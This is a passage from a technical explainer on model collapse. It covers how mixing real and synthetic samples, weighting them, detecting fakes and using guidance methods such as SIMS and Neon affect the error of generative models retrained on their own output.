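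Yi and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the FID fell quickly and levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best. The same kind of generator trained on all 60,000 images reached 17.56. Retraining without selection made the generator much worse, and with verifiers trained on fewer images, quality stopped improving early or even declined. Much of the improvement thus came from real images that the generator never trained on directly. Yi and colleagues also suspect that the verifier rejected unusual digits too often, which would have limited variety.

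In one language experiment, a verifier selected which of a small model's news summaries to use for retraining. The model's summaries improved over several rounds and then stabilised, while retraining without selection brought no clear gain. The verifier compared the output with human summaries, so the experiment provides little evidence about biased verifiers.

Whether selection prevents collapse therefore depends on the definition. Even a biased verifier keeps the error bounded in this regression model, but the final error can be far above that of the first fit. Adding real data in every round would reduce the bias. In the one-dimensional example, with unlimited samples, the estimate would settle at a distance from the truth of

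φ(1 − ρ)Δ/(1 − φρ),

where ρ = 0.8 is the fraction of the distance to θ_c that remains after each selection. That is 2% of the verifier's bias at φ = 0.1, 17% at φ = 0.5, 64% at φ = 0.9 and all of it at φ = 1.

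## Weighting real and fake samples differently

A developer who knows which samples are real can give them more influence than the fakes. Suppose the developer is again estimating the mean of a distribution with variance σ². Each round brings n new real samples and m fakes from the latest model, and the developer discards all of them after training. The new estimate is

w × (average of the real samples) + (1 − w) × (average of the fakes),

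where the weight w is between 0 and 1. Pooling all the samples without labels is the same as setting w to the real share, n/(n + m).

### The best weight

The average of the real samples has variance σ²/n. The fakes scatter around the latest model's mean, so their average contains that model's error plus new sampling noise with variance σ²/m. Let r be the variance of the estimate relative to that of one real batch, σ²/n. Let k = n/m be the number of real samples per fake, which is 1/λ. One round then turns r into

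r_new = w² + (1 − w)²(r + k).

In the long run r stops changing, which gives

r = (w² + k(1 − w)²)/(w(2 − w)).

The best weight follows from a standard rule for combining two independent, unbiased estimates, which is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance. Here the relative variances are 1 for the real average and r + k for the fake average. The best weight is therefore

w = (r + k)/(1 + r + k),

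and the variance of the combined estimate is the same fraction. In the long run r therefore equals w, and substituting w for r gives

w² + kw − k = 0, or w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2.

When there are as many fakes as real samples, k is 1 and w is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The relative variance is also about 0.618, compared with 0.667 for plain pooling and 1 for using the new real samples alone.

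| Fakes per real sample | φ | Relative variance with pooling | Best weight w, which is also the relative variance | Influence of one real sample relative to one fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10.5 |

The last column is 1/w. It rises with the number of fakes even though the total weight on the real samples falls.

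With one fake per real sample, the choice of weight hardly matters. Any w between 0.5 (pooling) and 0.75 keeps the variance within 8% of the minimum. Weighting makes a large difference only when fakes are the majority. With pooling, the relative variance is 1/(1 + φ), as in the earlier recursion for token frequencies with large samples, and it never falls below one half. With the best weight, it is roughly √k when k is small, so it tends to zero as the number of fakes grows.

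### Where the gain comes from

The fakes carry information from real batches that the developer has discarded. The estimate therefore gives weight w to the newest real batch, w(1 − w) to the one before, w(1 − w)² to the one before that, and so on. For w = 0.618, the first four weights are 62%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If the fakes added no noise of their own, the relative variance would be w/(2 − w), or 0.447. Their sampling noise adds the other 0.171.

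More fakes reduce that noise, so the developer can rely more on the old model and average over more past batches. For small k, the variance is about σ²/√(nm), so quadrupling the number of fakes halves it. With 100 real samples and 10,000 fakes per round, the estimate is about as accurate as one from 1,050 real samples.

A developer who kept all the real data would do better without any fakes, since the average of twenty real batches has a relative variance of 0.05. Even a developer who kept only the old model's mean could average it directly with the new real samples, which has the same effect as unlimited fakes. The golden ratio therefore comes from choosing to pass on information from the old model through exactly as many fakes as there are new real samples.

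Weighting can also conflict with deleting data for privacy reasons. If a company deletes its users' records, the gain from weighting depends on the old model still carrying information from those records.

### The general result

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse*, derived the same expression for r, which they write as C(w, k). They proved that the long-run error of the mean of a Gaussian in any number of dimensions is exactly C(w, k) times the error of one real batch. Varying the weights of individual samples within the real or the fake batch cannot improve on the best w.

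Adding fakes gives a lower long-run error than using only the new real samples exactly when w is above k/(k + 2). This threshold is 0.33 with one fake per real sample and 0.05 with ten. Pooling sets w to the real share, k/(k + 1), which is always above the threshold, so in this setting pooling always gives a lower long-run error than discarding the fakes.

The other threshold concerns the covariance. If w is at most

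1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)),

the expected squared error of the fitted covariance grows without limit. For m = 100 this threshold is about 0.01, and for larger m it is close to 1/m. In one dimension the reason is that resampling the fakes multiplies the expected square of the old variance by (m + 1)/(m − 1) each round, while weighting multiplies it by (1 − w)². If the product of these factors is 1 or more, the expectation never settles. As in the case of the narrowing bell curve, an infinite expectation can come from a few extreme runs. Above the threshold the error is finite, and for large samples it is again C(w, k) times that of one real batch.

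He and colleagues extended the result to generalized linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. In each round the developer maximises

w × (average log-likelihood of the real samples) + (1 − w) × (average log-likelihood of the fakes).

For large samples, the squared error of the parameters follows the same recursion as the mean, so the best weight is the same. The proof holds for a fixed number of rounds as the samples grow. It also assumes that the developer knows the distribution of the inputs, so that only the labels of the fakes depend on the model. With the best weight, the relative error after t rounds of retraining is w + (1 − w)^(2t+1). For k = 1 that is 0.67 after one round and 0.63 after two, which is close to the limit, w.

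The nonparametric case assumes no family of distributions. The model is the weighted list of the latest real and fake samples, and it generates by drawing from that list. The error is the average squared gap between the model's cumulative distribution and the true one. The expected error is at most 1/6, its value when the list has collapsed to copies of a single real sample. As the batches grow, the error goes to zero for any fixed w above zero, and the best weight approaches the value given by the same formula.

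In simulations with 100 real samples and 100 fakes per round, He and colleagues tried weights from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.02. Errors were smallest near 0.62 for Gaussian estimation, three kinds of regression and the nonparametric model. When fakes far outnumbered real samples, the best weight beat pooling in every model.

They then used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people that is a standard test for income prediction. They fitted a logistic regression to the whole dataset and treated its parameters as the truth. They then trained for 100 rounds on five numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, using equal numbers of real and generated samples (the article gives both 500 and 1,000 per round). The errors were again smallest at a weight near 0.62, both for the regression and for the distributions of job type, education and marital status. This supports the formula outside simulated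 data, but only for models with few parameters and many samples per parameter.

### More parameters than samples

Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training samples. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) studies a linear version of this situation, with more input variables (d) than samples (n). The inputs stay the same in every round. Each input receives a new real label and a fake label from the latest model, and the developer trains on the weighted average of the two. There is one fake label per real label, so k = 1.

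When d exceeds n, many linear rules fit the training labels exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance σ² and the true coefficients have squared length b, the long-run error on new data is

σ²·C(w, 1)·n/(d − n) + b(1 − n/d).

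The second term is squared bias, from the directions that the n inputs do not cover. Neither real nor fake labels for those inputs give any information about these directions, so w does not affect this term. The best weight is therefore again given by the golden ratio, and Garg and colleagues proved that this also holds for correlated inputs, as long as the variances in all directions stay within fixed bounds. With d = 2n and σ² = b = 1, the error is 1.50 with real labels alone, 1.17 with equal weights and 1.12 with the best weight. Squared bias accounts for 0.50 of the error in each case, so the best weight reduces the variance by 38% but the total error by only a quarter, compared with using real labels alone.

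The weight can also change from round to round. For k = 1, the best weights are ratios of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2/3, 5/8, 13/21, ...) that approach 0.618. The long-run error is the same as with a fixed weight, and in simulations the two methods were hard to tell apart after the first round.

Changing the weight between rounds matters more when there are many fakes. In the mean-estimation example with 100 fakes per real sample, the best fixed weight leaves a relative variance of 0.22 after ten rounds of retraining, while the best changing weights leave 0.12. The fixed weight, 0.10, gives the new real samples too little influence early on, when the old model has seen little data. He et al. consider a compromise that keeps the weight fixed during a run but chooses it based on the planned number of rounds, T. With enough fakes, the error then falls like (log T)/T, compared with 1/T if all the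 real data were kept.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty P on the squared size of the coefficients, which reduces noise but shrinks the fitted rule towards zero. When training includes fake labels, this shrinkage repeats in every round. Consider one direction of the input space, in which the true coefficient is β and the inputs have average square s. One fit multiplies the coefficient behind its labels by s/(s + P). Ignoring noise, the long-run coefficient u therefore satisfies

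u = (s/(s + P))·(wβ + (1 − w)u),

which gives

u = (s/(s + P/w))·β.

Retraining therefore has the same bias as a single fit with penalty P/w, so halving the real weight w doubles the effective penalty. For s = 1 and P = 0.1, the model keeps 91% of the coefficient when trained on real labels alone, 83% at w = 0.5 and 50% at w = 0.1.

This bias is a reason to raise the real weight w above 0.618, but ridge regression also changes the variance, and in noisy problems the best weight can be lower. Garg and colleagues proved that the best weight is at least one half in three cases: inputs that are independent with equal variance, a true rule made up of many small random effects, and inputs with extra variance in one direction. They split the long-run variance into two factors. One is w² + (1 − w)², which comes from the label noise added in each round and is smallest at w = 0.5. The other measures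 how much noise survives from earlier rounds and falls as w rises, as does the bias. Raising w when it is below one half therefore lowers the bias and both variance factors, so the best weight can't be below one half.

The bound depends on having one fake label per real label. If each input had several fake labels and the developer averaged them, the first factor would become w² + k(1 − w)², which is smallest when w equals the real share. The same argument then shows only that the real weight should be at least the real share. With ten fake labels per real one, the real share is 0.09.

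The best weight approaches 0.618 as the penalty tends to zero, and 1 as the penalty grows without limit. In the first two cases, it also rises with the signal-to-noise ratio. In a simulation where the noise variance was 64 times the squared length of the true rule, the best weight was close to one half.

### When the inputs change

If each round has new inputs, the weight also affects the bias of minimum-norm interpolation, because the old model missed some directions of the input space and its fake labels contain the resulting errors. For independent inputs and d = 2n, Garg and colleagues' formula gives a best weight of 0.61 when b = σ² and 0.72 when b = 5σ². The golden ratio no longer gives the best weight, but fake samples still help. When b = σ², they lower the error from 1.50 to 1.11.

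The outcome can be much worse if real and fake labels belong to different inputs. Suppose each round has n inputs with real labels and n others with fake labels, and the developer interpolates all 2n at once. Garg and colleagues proved that the error grows without limit when d is between 2n and about 2.6n. Each round multiplies the squared bias by at least

n(d − n)/(d(d − 2n)),

which is 2.7 for d = 2.2n. Where the old model is wrong, its labels contradict the real ones. With barely more coefficients than labels, the rule needs very large coefficients to fit both exactly, and these amplify the old error.

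So the model may still collapse even if half the labels are real and new in every round. Giving the real samples more weight in the training loss would not help, because the rule fits every label exactly, which makes every loss zero whatever its weight. Neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly may respond weakly to loss weights for the same reason, although neither paper tests this. Weighting works in the main set-up because the developer averages two labels for the same input before fitting.

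### Without fresh real labels

Weighting can't improve the estimate if the real labels are the same in every round. In the interpolation model with fixed inputs, Garg and colleagues found that the variance is then

1/(w(2 − w))

times that of the first model, and the bias does not change. The factor is 1.17 at w = 0.618, 1.33 at w = 0.5 and 5.3 at w = 0.1. The best weight is 1, which means ignoring the fakes.

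The limit on closed loops applies here too. Each later model contains the original estimate in full, plus noise from the fake samples. That noise fades faster when real samples are weighted more heavily.

### Unknown origin and persistent errors

Weighting requires the developer to know which samples are real. Without that information, the developer can only pool them. He et al. name this requirement as a key limitation, since data from the web often lack reliable information about their source, and suggest watermarks as one remedy.

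Imperfect labels can still be useful if the fakes come from the model itself. Suppose there are ten fakes per real sample and a detector mistakes 5% of the fakes for real. A third of the samples labeled real are then fakes. With the weight still at 0.27, the relative variance of the mean rises from 0.27 to 0.32, well below the 0.52 that results from pooling.

Errors that persist in the generator are more damaging. All the best weights for the mean assume that the fakes are centred on the latest estimate. Suppose the sampler instead shifts the mean of the fakes by a small amount s in every round. The long-run bias is then

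s(1 − w)/w.

At the supposedly best weights, the accumulated error is 0.62s with one fake per real sample, 2.7s with ten and 9.5s with a hundred. The old model's repeated errors build up more when a developer relies on it more to reduce noise.

With n = 100, σ = 1, ten fakes per real sample and a shift of 0.05, the long-run mean squared errors are:

| Real weight | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
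|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (pooling) | 0.2500 | 0.0052 | 0.2552 |
| 0.27 (best without a shift) | 0.0182 | 0.0027 | 0.0209 |
| 0.60 | 0.0011 | 0.0045 | 0.0056 |
| 1 (real samples only) | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Compared with discarding the fakes, using the weight from the formula for unbiased fakes doubles the error, while a real weight of 0.6 nearly halves it. The best real weight therefore depends on both the size of the shift and the number of fakes, and a developer would have to estimate it by testing on real data. As the batches grow, the best real weight moves towards 1, because the noise shrinks but the shift does not.

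An outside generator whose mean is off by δ leaves a bias of (1 − w)δ, which does not build up over the rounds.

A changing target has much the same effect as a biased generator. Garg and colleagues mention drift as one reason old real labels may become unreliable, but a model trained on outdated labels also produces outdated fake samples. The faster the target changes, the more weight the newest real samples need.

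## Recovering the target when samples are not labelled

A developer who cannot tell real samples from fakes sees only draws from the pooled distribution q = (1 − φ)p* + φg. With unlimited samples, the developer could learn q exactly. Whether q determines the target p* depends on what else the developer knows about φ and g.

Suppose every sample is either A or B. The target p* is (0.7, 0.3), the generator g is (0.5, 0.5) and φ is 0.4, so the pool's distribution is (0.62, 0.38).

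### Known generator, known fake share

In this case the developer can subtract the fakes:

p* = (q − φg)/(1 − φ).

For outcome A this gives (0.62 − 0.4 × 0.5)/0.6 = 0.7. Because 1/(1 − φ) equals 1 + λ, the same formula is

p* = q + λ(q − g).

The fakes shifted the pool towards g, and the correction moves it back along the same line. Here λ is 2/3, so the corrected value is 0.62 + (2/3) × 0.12, which is again 0.7.

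Dividing by 1 − φ also magnifies sampling noise. It multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − φ)², which is 2.8 at φ = 0.4 and 100 at φ = 0.9. With 1,000 pooled samples, the variance of A's estimated share rises from 0.00024 to 0.00065. The 600 real samples alone would give 0.00035, so the missing labels nearly double the variance. Subtraction still gives a much lower error here, because the uncorrected pool has a squared bias of 0.0064. Below about 65 pooled samples, the uncorrected estimate has the lower error.

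The developer also needs an accurate value for φ. Assuming 0.5 instead of 0.4 gives an estimate of 0.74 for A. Assuming anything above 0.57 overshoots so far that the estimate is worse than it would be with no correction.

*From Collapse to Improvement* suggests this kind of correction for retraining loops, with the latest model as g and an estimated φ. The correction removes the latest model's error from the new estimate, but it also removes what that model learned from earlier real data. Let R₀ again be the error of a fit to one full batch of real samples. If each batch replaces the last, plain pooling settles at about 1.2R₀ for φ = 0.4, while subtraction gives about 2.8R₀ in every round. At φ = 0.9, pooling settles at about 5.3R₀ and subtraction gives 100R₀. For φ = 0.4, subtraction beats pooling in a given round only if the latest model's error is above roughly 11R₀, which may happen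 early on or after the target changes.

### Known generator, unknown fake share

If the developer knows g but not φ, the data are consistent with every φ that makes no target probability negative. The formula gives outcome B a target probability of (0.38 − 0.5φ)/(1 − φ), which is negative once φ exceeds 0.76. So φ could be anything from 0 to 0.76, and the target probability of A anything from 0.62 to 1. More pooled data would not narrow either range.

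Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. The task is to find the weight of a known component in a mixture whose other component is unknown. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives a short proof that the weight is not uniquely determined in general, because one can always count some of the known component as part of the unknown one without changing the mixture.

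Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, restored uniqueness by requiring that the unknown component not itself be a mixture containing the known one. Later papers call this condition irreducibility. Under it, φ is the largest value that fits the data, which is the smallest ratio of q to g over all outcomes. A slightly stronger condition, in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019), requires in this setting that the generator produce some kind of sample that never occurs in the real world.

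The example fails the condition, because (0.7, 0.3) is 60% generator and 40% pure A. A developer who assumed irreducibility would conclude that φ is 0.76 and that real samples are always A. In general, the method returns

φ + (1 − φ)m,

where m is the smallest ratio of p* to g, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Someone who knew m from another source could solve for φ. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) offers a weaker sufficient condition and a procedure that removes the bias of existing estimators when that condition holds.

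Now suppose that a tenth of the generator's samples have a glitch, C, that real samples never have, and that the rest are evenly split between A and B. The pool becomes (0.60, 0.36, 0.04), and its ratios to g are 1.33, 0.8 and 0.4. The smallest ratio, 0.4, is the true φ, so subtraction recovers the target. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical mark that some generators add to their output, can serve as C, but the method would count fakes from generators without one as real.

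Long documents and images probably come close to meeting the condition, since they contain many small clues about whether they are real or generated. Short answers and class labels often do not, because people and models give the same ones.

For any set of outcomes, φ is at most the set's share of the pool divided by its share of the generator's output. An estimator can therefore use classifiers to search for the set with the lowest ratio. That set may be very rare, which makes its ratio noisy when estimated from finite data. Blanchard and co-authors prove that a careful search converges to the true φ under irreducibility, but *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) points out that the convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

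They also find that, with enough data, a developer can show that a pool contains some real samples, because it differs from pure generator output. But when the number of possible outcomes is infinite, no method that is valid for all distributions can show that a pool contains fakes, even under irreducibility. The real distribution might match the generator everywhere except in a region too rare to appear in the sample.

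A small trusted set of real samples helps a great deal. If the developer knows q and g, all the possible targets lie on one line, however many outcomes there are. The developer then needs the trusted samples to estimate only one number, φ, instead of a probability for each of 50,000 tokens.

### Unknown generator

Suppose instead that the developer knows φ = 0.4 but the fakes could follow any distribution. The target probability of A could then be anything from (0.62 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 0.37, if every fake is A, up to 1. If φ is also unknown, any target is consistent with the pool.

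This is the contamination model of the statistician Peter Huber, in which an adversary may choose the bad samples. Two targets p and p′ can produce the same pool, with suitable fakes, whenever

TV(p, p′) ≤ φ/(1 − φ) = λ.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this fact to derive a general lower bound. An estimator given the same pool in both cases must be at least λ/2 from one of the two targets. With 1% fakes, the worst-case total variation error is at least about 0.005.

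For the mean of a distribution in d dimensions, the lower bound on the squared error is of order d/n or φ², whichever is larger. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the same pattern more generally, as the larger of the error from clean data and the error from targets that contamination makes indistinguishable. With 100 dimensions and 1% fakes, the two terms are equal at a million samples, and after that more data hardly helps. The floor under Huber's model applies to every method, whereas the regression floor of φ²c², which also scales with φ², applied to one method of fitting.

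Robust estimators can come close to this limit. If a tenth of the samples from a standard bell curve are arbitrarily bad, the average can be off by any amount, but the median moves by at most 0.14 standard deviations. Robust estimators help little against a modern generator, because its errors are subtle. If the fakes' mean is off by 0.1 standard deviations, the average and the median both move by about 0.01.

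### Fakes from a loop that has reached the target

When the latest model supplies all the fakes and has already reached the target, g and q both equal p*, so the pool follows (0.7, 0.3) at any fake share. The developer still cannot work out φ, but no longer needs it to recover the target.

The developer can even recognise this state without labels. Since

q − g = (1 − φ)(p* − g),

the pool and the model agree exactly only if the model is already at the target, provided some real data keep arriving.

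The rounds before that point determine φ if it stays constant. The generator starts at (0.5, 0.5), and the first retrained model gives A a probability of 0.62. That model then supplies the fakes for the next pool, in which A's share is 0.668. The generator's probability of A rose by 0.12 and the pool's share of A rose by 0.048, so φ is 0.048/0.12 = 0.4. This calculation needs two pools but no labels. With finite samples it works best early on, because later changes are small and hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

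Both arguments fail if an outside generator also contributes, because the model can then settle on a mixture of real samples and outside fakes while matching its pool perfectly. If the sampler distorts, the settled model matches the pool but not its own samples. This mismatch shows that the sampler is distorting, but correcting for it again requires φ.

### Filtering with an imperfect detector

Instead of correcting the pool as a whole, a developer can try to remove the fakes one by one. Suppose a detector wrongly discards a share e₁ of the real samples and wrongly keeps a share e₂ of the fakes. Out of N pooled samples, (1 − φ)(1 − e₁)N real ones and φe₂N fakes remain. The real share is now

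(1 − φ)(1 − e₁) / [(1 − φ)(1 − e₁) + φe₂],

the formula that Bakshi and Chakraborty give. In terms of the fake-to-real ratio it is simply

λ_new = λ·e₂/(1 − e₁).

With φ = 0.4 and both error rates at 10%, the detector keeps 54 real samples and 4 fakes out of every 100 samples. The fake share falls from 40% to 7%, and the estimate for A rises from 0.62 to 0.686. For 1,000 samples, the mean squared error is 0.00056, slightly lower than with subtraction. For 100,000 samples, subtraction is about thirty times more accurate, because the estimate from the filtered pool still has a bias of 0.014. A developer who knows the detector's error rates can filter first and then subtract the contribution of the remaining fakes.

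The formula assumes that the detector's error rate on real samples is the same for every outcome. Suppose a detector removes every fake but also discards 5% of real A samples and 20% of real B samples. The remaining data are entirely real, but A makes up 73.5% of them instead of 70%. Detectors that misclassify unusual or repetitive human writing as machine output would similarly reduce the share of those kinds of writing in the data.

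Removing the model's own fakes can also increase the error. In the replacement scheme with φ = 0.4, the 10% detector raises the long-run error from about 1.2R₀ to 1.7R₀. Detection helps far more when old data accumulate and most new samples are fake.

Any detector faces a limit set by the distance between the two sources:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − TV(p*, g).

In the two-outcome example, TV is 0.2, so the error rates of a detector that uses only the outcome add up to at least 0.8. One such detector, which rejects every B as fake, raises the real share from 60% to 68% but leaves only A samples. The 10% detector above must therefore use other clues, such as writing style.

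The same distance determines how much bias the fakes cause, because pooling moves the learned distribution by φ·TV(p*, g). As a generator improves, the detectability of its samples and the bias they cause both shrink in proportion to this distance. If the generator in the example improved to (0.69, 0.31), the error rates would add up to at least 0.99, but the bias for A would be only 0.004.

Even this small bias exceeds the sampling error once there are more than about 13,000 samples. Rare kinds of data are a worse problem. If one real photograph in a thousand shows a ferret and the generator differs from the target only by leaving ferrets out, TV is 0.001 and detecting individual fakes is nearly impossible. At φ = 0.4, the model would still generate 40% too few ferrets.

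### What detectors achieve

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a small detector on human text and the output of 27 language models. It was right 94.8% of the time on similar text and 86.1% on unfamiliar subjects and a new generator, GPT-4. If the detector mislabels human and generated text at the same rate, filtering at 86.1% accuracy cuts λ about sixfold. That reduces the share of fakes from 40% to 10% in one pool, but only from 90% to 59% in another.

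They gave each passage a weight that fell as the detector's estimated probability of machine authorship rose, rather than using a hard cut-off, and sampled the training set using these weights. They tested this on GPT-2 and on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, over nine rounds of retraining. The pools mixed Wikipedia passages with passages whose second half a model had written.

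Training on the whole pool made the models worse from round to round, and resampling prevented this. Resampling lowered the final perplexity by 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven of twelve settings and by 26% in the twelfth. In pools that were half human, it also beat training on the human passages alone. But the resampled sets were 50% larger than the pool, or about three times the size of its human part, so longer training may explain some of that advantage.

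A developer may also want to judge a whole collection before training on it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a score that needs neither labels nor access to the generator. It combines three statistics: the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much a text's predictability varies across three small language models. The score is the distance between the collection's statistics and those of a reference sample written before generators were common.

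In tests on single documents from four small generators, a generated document scored higher than a human one between 81% and 97% of the time. Each test used only a dozen documents of each kind. On artificial collections with known fake shares, vocabulary variety alone tracked the share better than the combined score did. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. With a threshold set on a separate clean sample, the rate was between 4% and 7% in all six domains, although most of those test texts came from templates.

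Myakala and colleagues' design is promising but has little evidence behind it so far. In their small fine-tuning test, removing the most suspicious parts of a collection brought no benefit, because the fakes had done no measurable harm. When they removed too much, the model lost facts it should have learned. They acknowledge these limits, and they have not yet tested text from models trained on other models' output or compared their score with established detectors.

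The fake share also cannot be worked out from such a score alone. A pool's distance from real text depends on the product of φ and the generator's distance from real text, so a pool with 20% crude fakes can score the same as one with 80% good fakes. This matters less for judging bias, which depends on the same product. But a change of subject or period also moves a collection away from the reference sample, and the score would not distinguish this from contamination.

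### Using fakes as a direction to move away from

Neural networks have no explicit probabilities to subtract, but several methods apply a similar correction to the network itself. These methods don't require labels on the training pool, because the developer generates a new set of samples and so knows they are fake.

Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, introduced SIMS for diffusion models. The developer trains a base model, generates samples from it and fine-tunes a copy on those samples. During generation, SIMS combines the scores of the two networks:

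(1 + w)·(score of the base model) − w·(score of the copy).

Neon, the method whose failures Goyal and Yadav examined, applies the same formula to the parameters. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, compute

θ_new = (1 + w)θ_base − wθ_copy

and then discard the copy. SIMS doubles the work of generating an image. Neon adds nothing at that stage, and its extra training usually costs less than 1% of the original training.

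Both formulas have the form of the subtraction rule, p* = (1 + λ)q − λg, with an adjustable strength w in place of λ, but the reasoning is different. Suppose the target has variance 1 and each round of training and sampling loses a tenth of the variance. The base model then has variance 0.9 and the copy 0.81. The second loss, 0.09, has the same direction and about the same size as the first, 0.1, so extrapolating with w = 1 gives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99.

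This works only if the base model is narrower than the target. A variance of 1.1, for example, would grow to 1.21. If self-training didn't change the model, there would be no direction to follow, so the guidance in SIMS fades as the number of fakes grows without limit. A fake set about as large as the real one worked well.

The correction in the Neon paper works only if fine-tuning on the model's own samples moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on real data. A small enough step in the opposite direction then lowers that loss. The paper proves that this condition holds for models close to the best one when the sampler favours high-probability outputs in a suitable way. With samplers that favour unlikely outputs, the correction would normally make a good model worse.

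On image benchmarks, both methods lowered the FID considerably:

| Dataset and base model | FID of the base model | With SIMS | With Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EDM | 1.97 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| FFHQ-64 faces, EDM | 2.39 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, EDM2-S | 1.58 | 0.92 | – |
| ImageNet at 256 × 256, xAR-L | 1.28 | – | 1.02 |
| ImageNet at 512 × 512, EDM2-S | 2.56 | 1.73 | – |

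Several further tests support Neon's proposed mechanism. As w increased, precision fell and recall rose up to a point, as expected if the method restores neglected kinds of images. Fakes from a different type of generator also helped the CIFAR-10 model, though less than the model's own fakes did. Corrupted real photographs did not help, so the direction has to come from a generator's characteristic errors, not just any bad data.

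The gains are consistent with the limit on closed loops, and these loops were not completely closed anyway. In both papers the researchers chose w, and often the amount of fine-tuning, to get the lowest FID, which compares the output with real images. A developer without trustworthy real data could not choose w this way.

SIMS is also relevant to unlabelled pools. Its developers mixed fakes from an earlier model into the real training images, trained a new base model on everything and then applied SIMS. The results were no worse than with real images alone when they added up to about 30,000 fakes to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images (φ = 0.38) or up to 15,000 to the 70,000 faces (φ = 0.18). The best CIFAR-10 result, an FID of 1.33, came from a training set that included fakes, and the researchers could not explain why.

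With larger fake shares, SIMS reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The experiment ran for 100 rounds on a two-dimensional Gaussian, with the same 1,000 real samples and new fake samples in each round. The table gives the final distance from the target as a multiple of the first model's distance.

| Fakes per round | φ | Ordinary training | SIMS with the best w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.11 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
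| 250 | 0.20 | 2.46 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 6.69 | 1.20 |

In these tests, the fakes in the pool came from the same kind of model as the one being corrected, so their errors probably resembled its own. Web data contain the output of many generators with different errors, and neither paper tests a pool like that. Training the correction takes less compute with a later method, described in *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026). The method leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a small added component on the model's own samples. It then uses the difference between that component's rough prediction and the model's final one to steer generation.

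## Synthetic text in language-model training

The formulas so far treat fakes as independent draws from a generator that imitates the target. But developers who add synthetic text to pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, usually have an existing model rewrite real web pages or write new text on a given topic. These two methods affect the trained model very differently.

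### Rewritten pages and synthetic textbooks

At Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared both methods by training more than a thousand language models. Their natural text was unfiltered web text from Common Crawl. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, produced three kinds of synthetic text:

- **Article rewrites:** the generator turned a web page into an article in the style of Wikipedia.
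- **Question-and-answer rewrites:** it turned a page into a list of questions with answers.
- **Textbooks:** it drafted a ten-chapter outline from a page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

One source page advertised a cooler for old Porsches. The article rewrite kept the finishes, the delivery time and the model years. The question-and-answer version included a question about where the bolts go, based on a misreading of "bolts in stock location". For the textbooks, an outline about a baseball team's spring training listed the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's fields. A generator that writes a chapter from such an outline has no source page to use to correct the error.

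Kang and colleagues trained models with between 100 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Synthetic text made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the training set. They measured the loss on Wikipedia articles and on 14 kinds of English text, including books, research papers and legal documents. In a finer search, they trained about 400 more models of up to 1 billion parameters on ten different shares of synthetic text.

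| Synthetic text | Training on it alone | Best share in the finer search |
|---|---|---|
| Article rewrites | No clear gain over web text | About 30% at every scale |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | No clear gain over web text | About 50% for small models and datasets, about 30% for larger ones |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Often below 5% for small models and datasets, higher for larger ones |

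The finer search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the 30% figure is approximate, though 33% worked well in the main runs.

With a large data budget, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same test loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. This speedup doesn't count the computation used for rewriting. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while reading or writing a token takes two. For a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the mixed set therefore takes about two and a half times as much computation per token as web text alone, but it still reduces the total computation needed to reach the same loss by a factor of two to four.

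The share mattered more for the textbooks. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained on 33% textbooks overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a model trained on 67% textbooks stayed behind. With the data fixed at 50 billion tokens, the advantage of 33% textbooks shrank as the model grew, and 67% rewrites became slightly worse than 33%. These effects of model size agree with the regression theory, in which a larger model can represent more of the rule that the fakes follow.

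### Whether this is collapse

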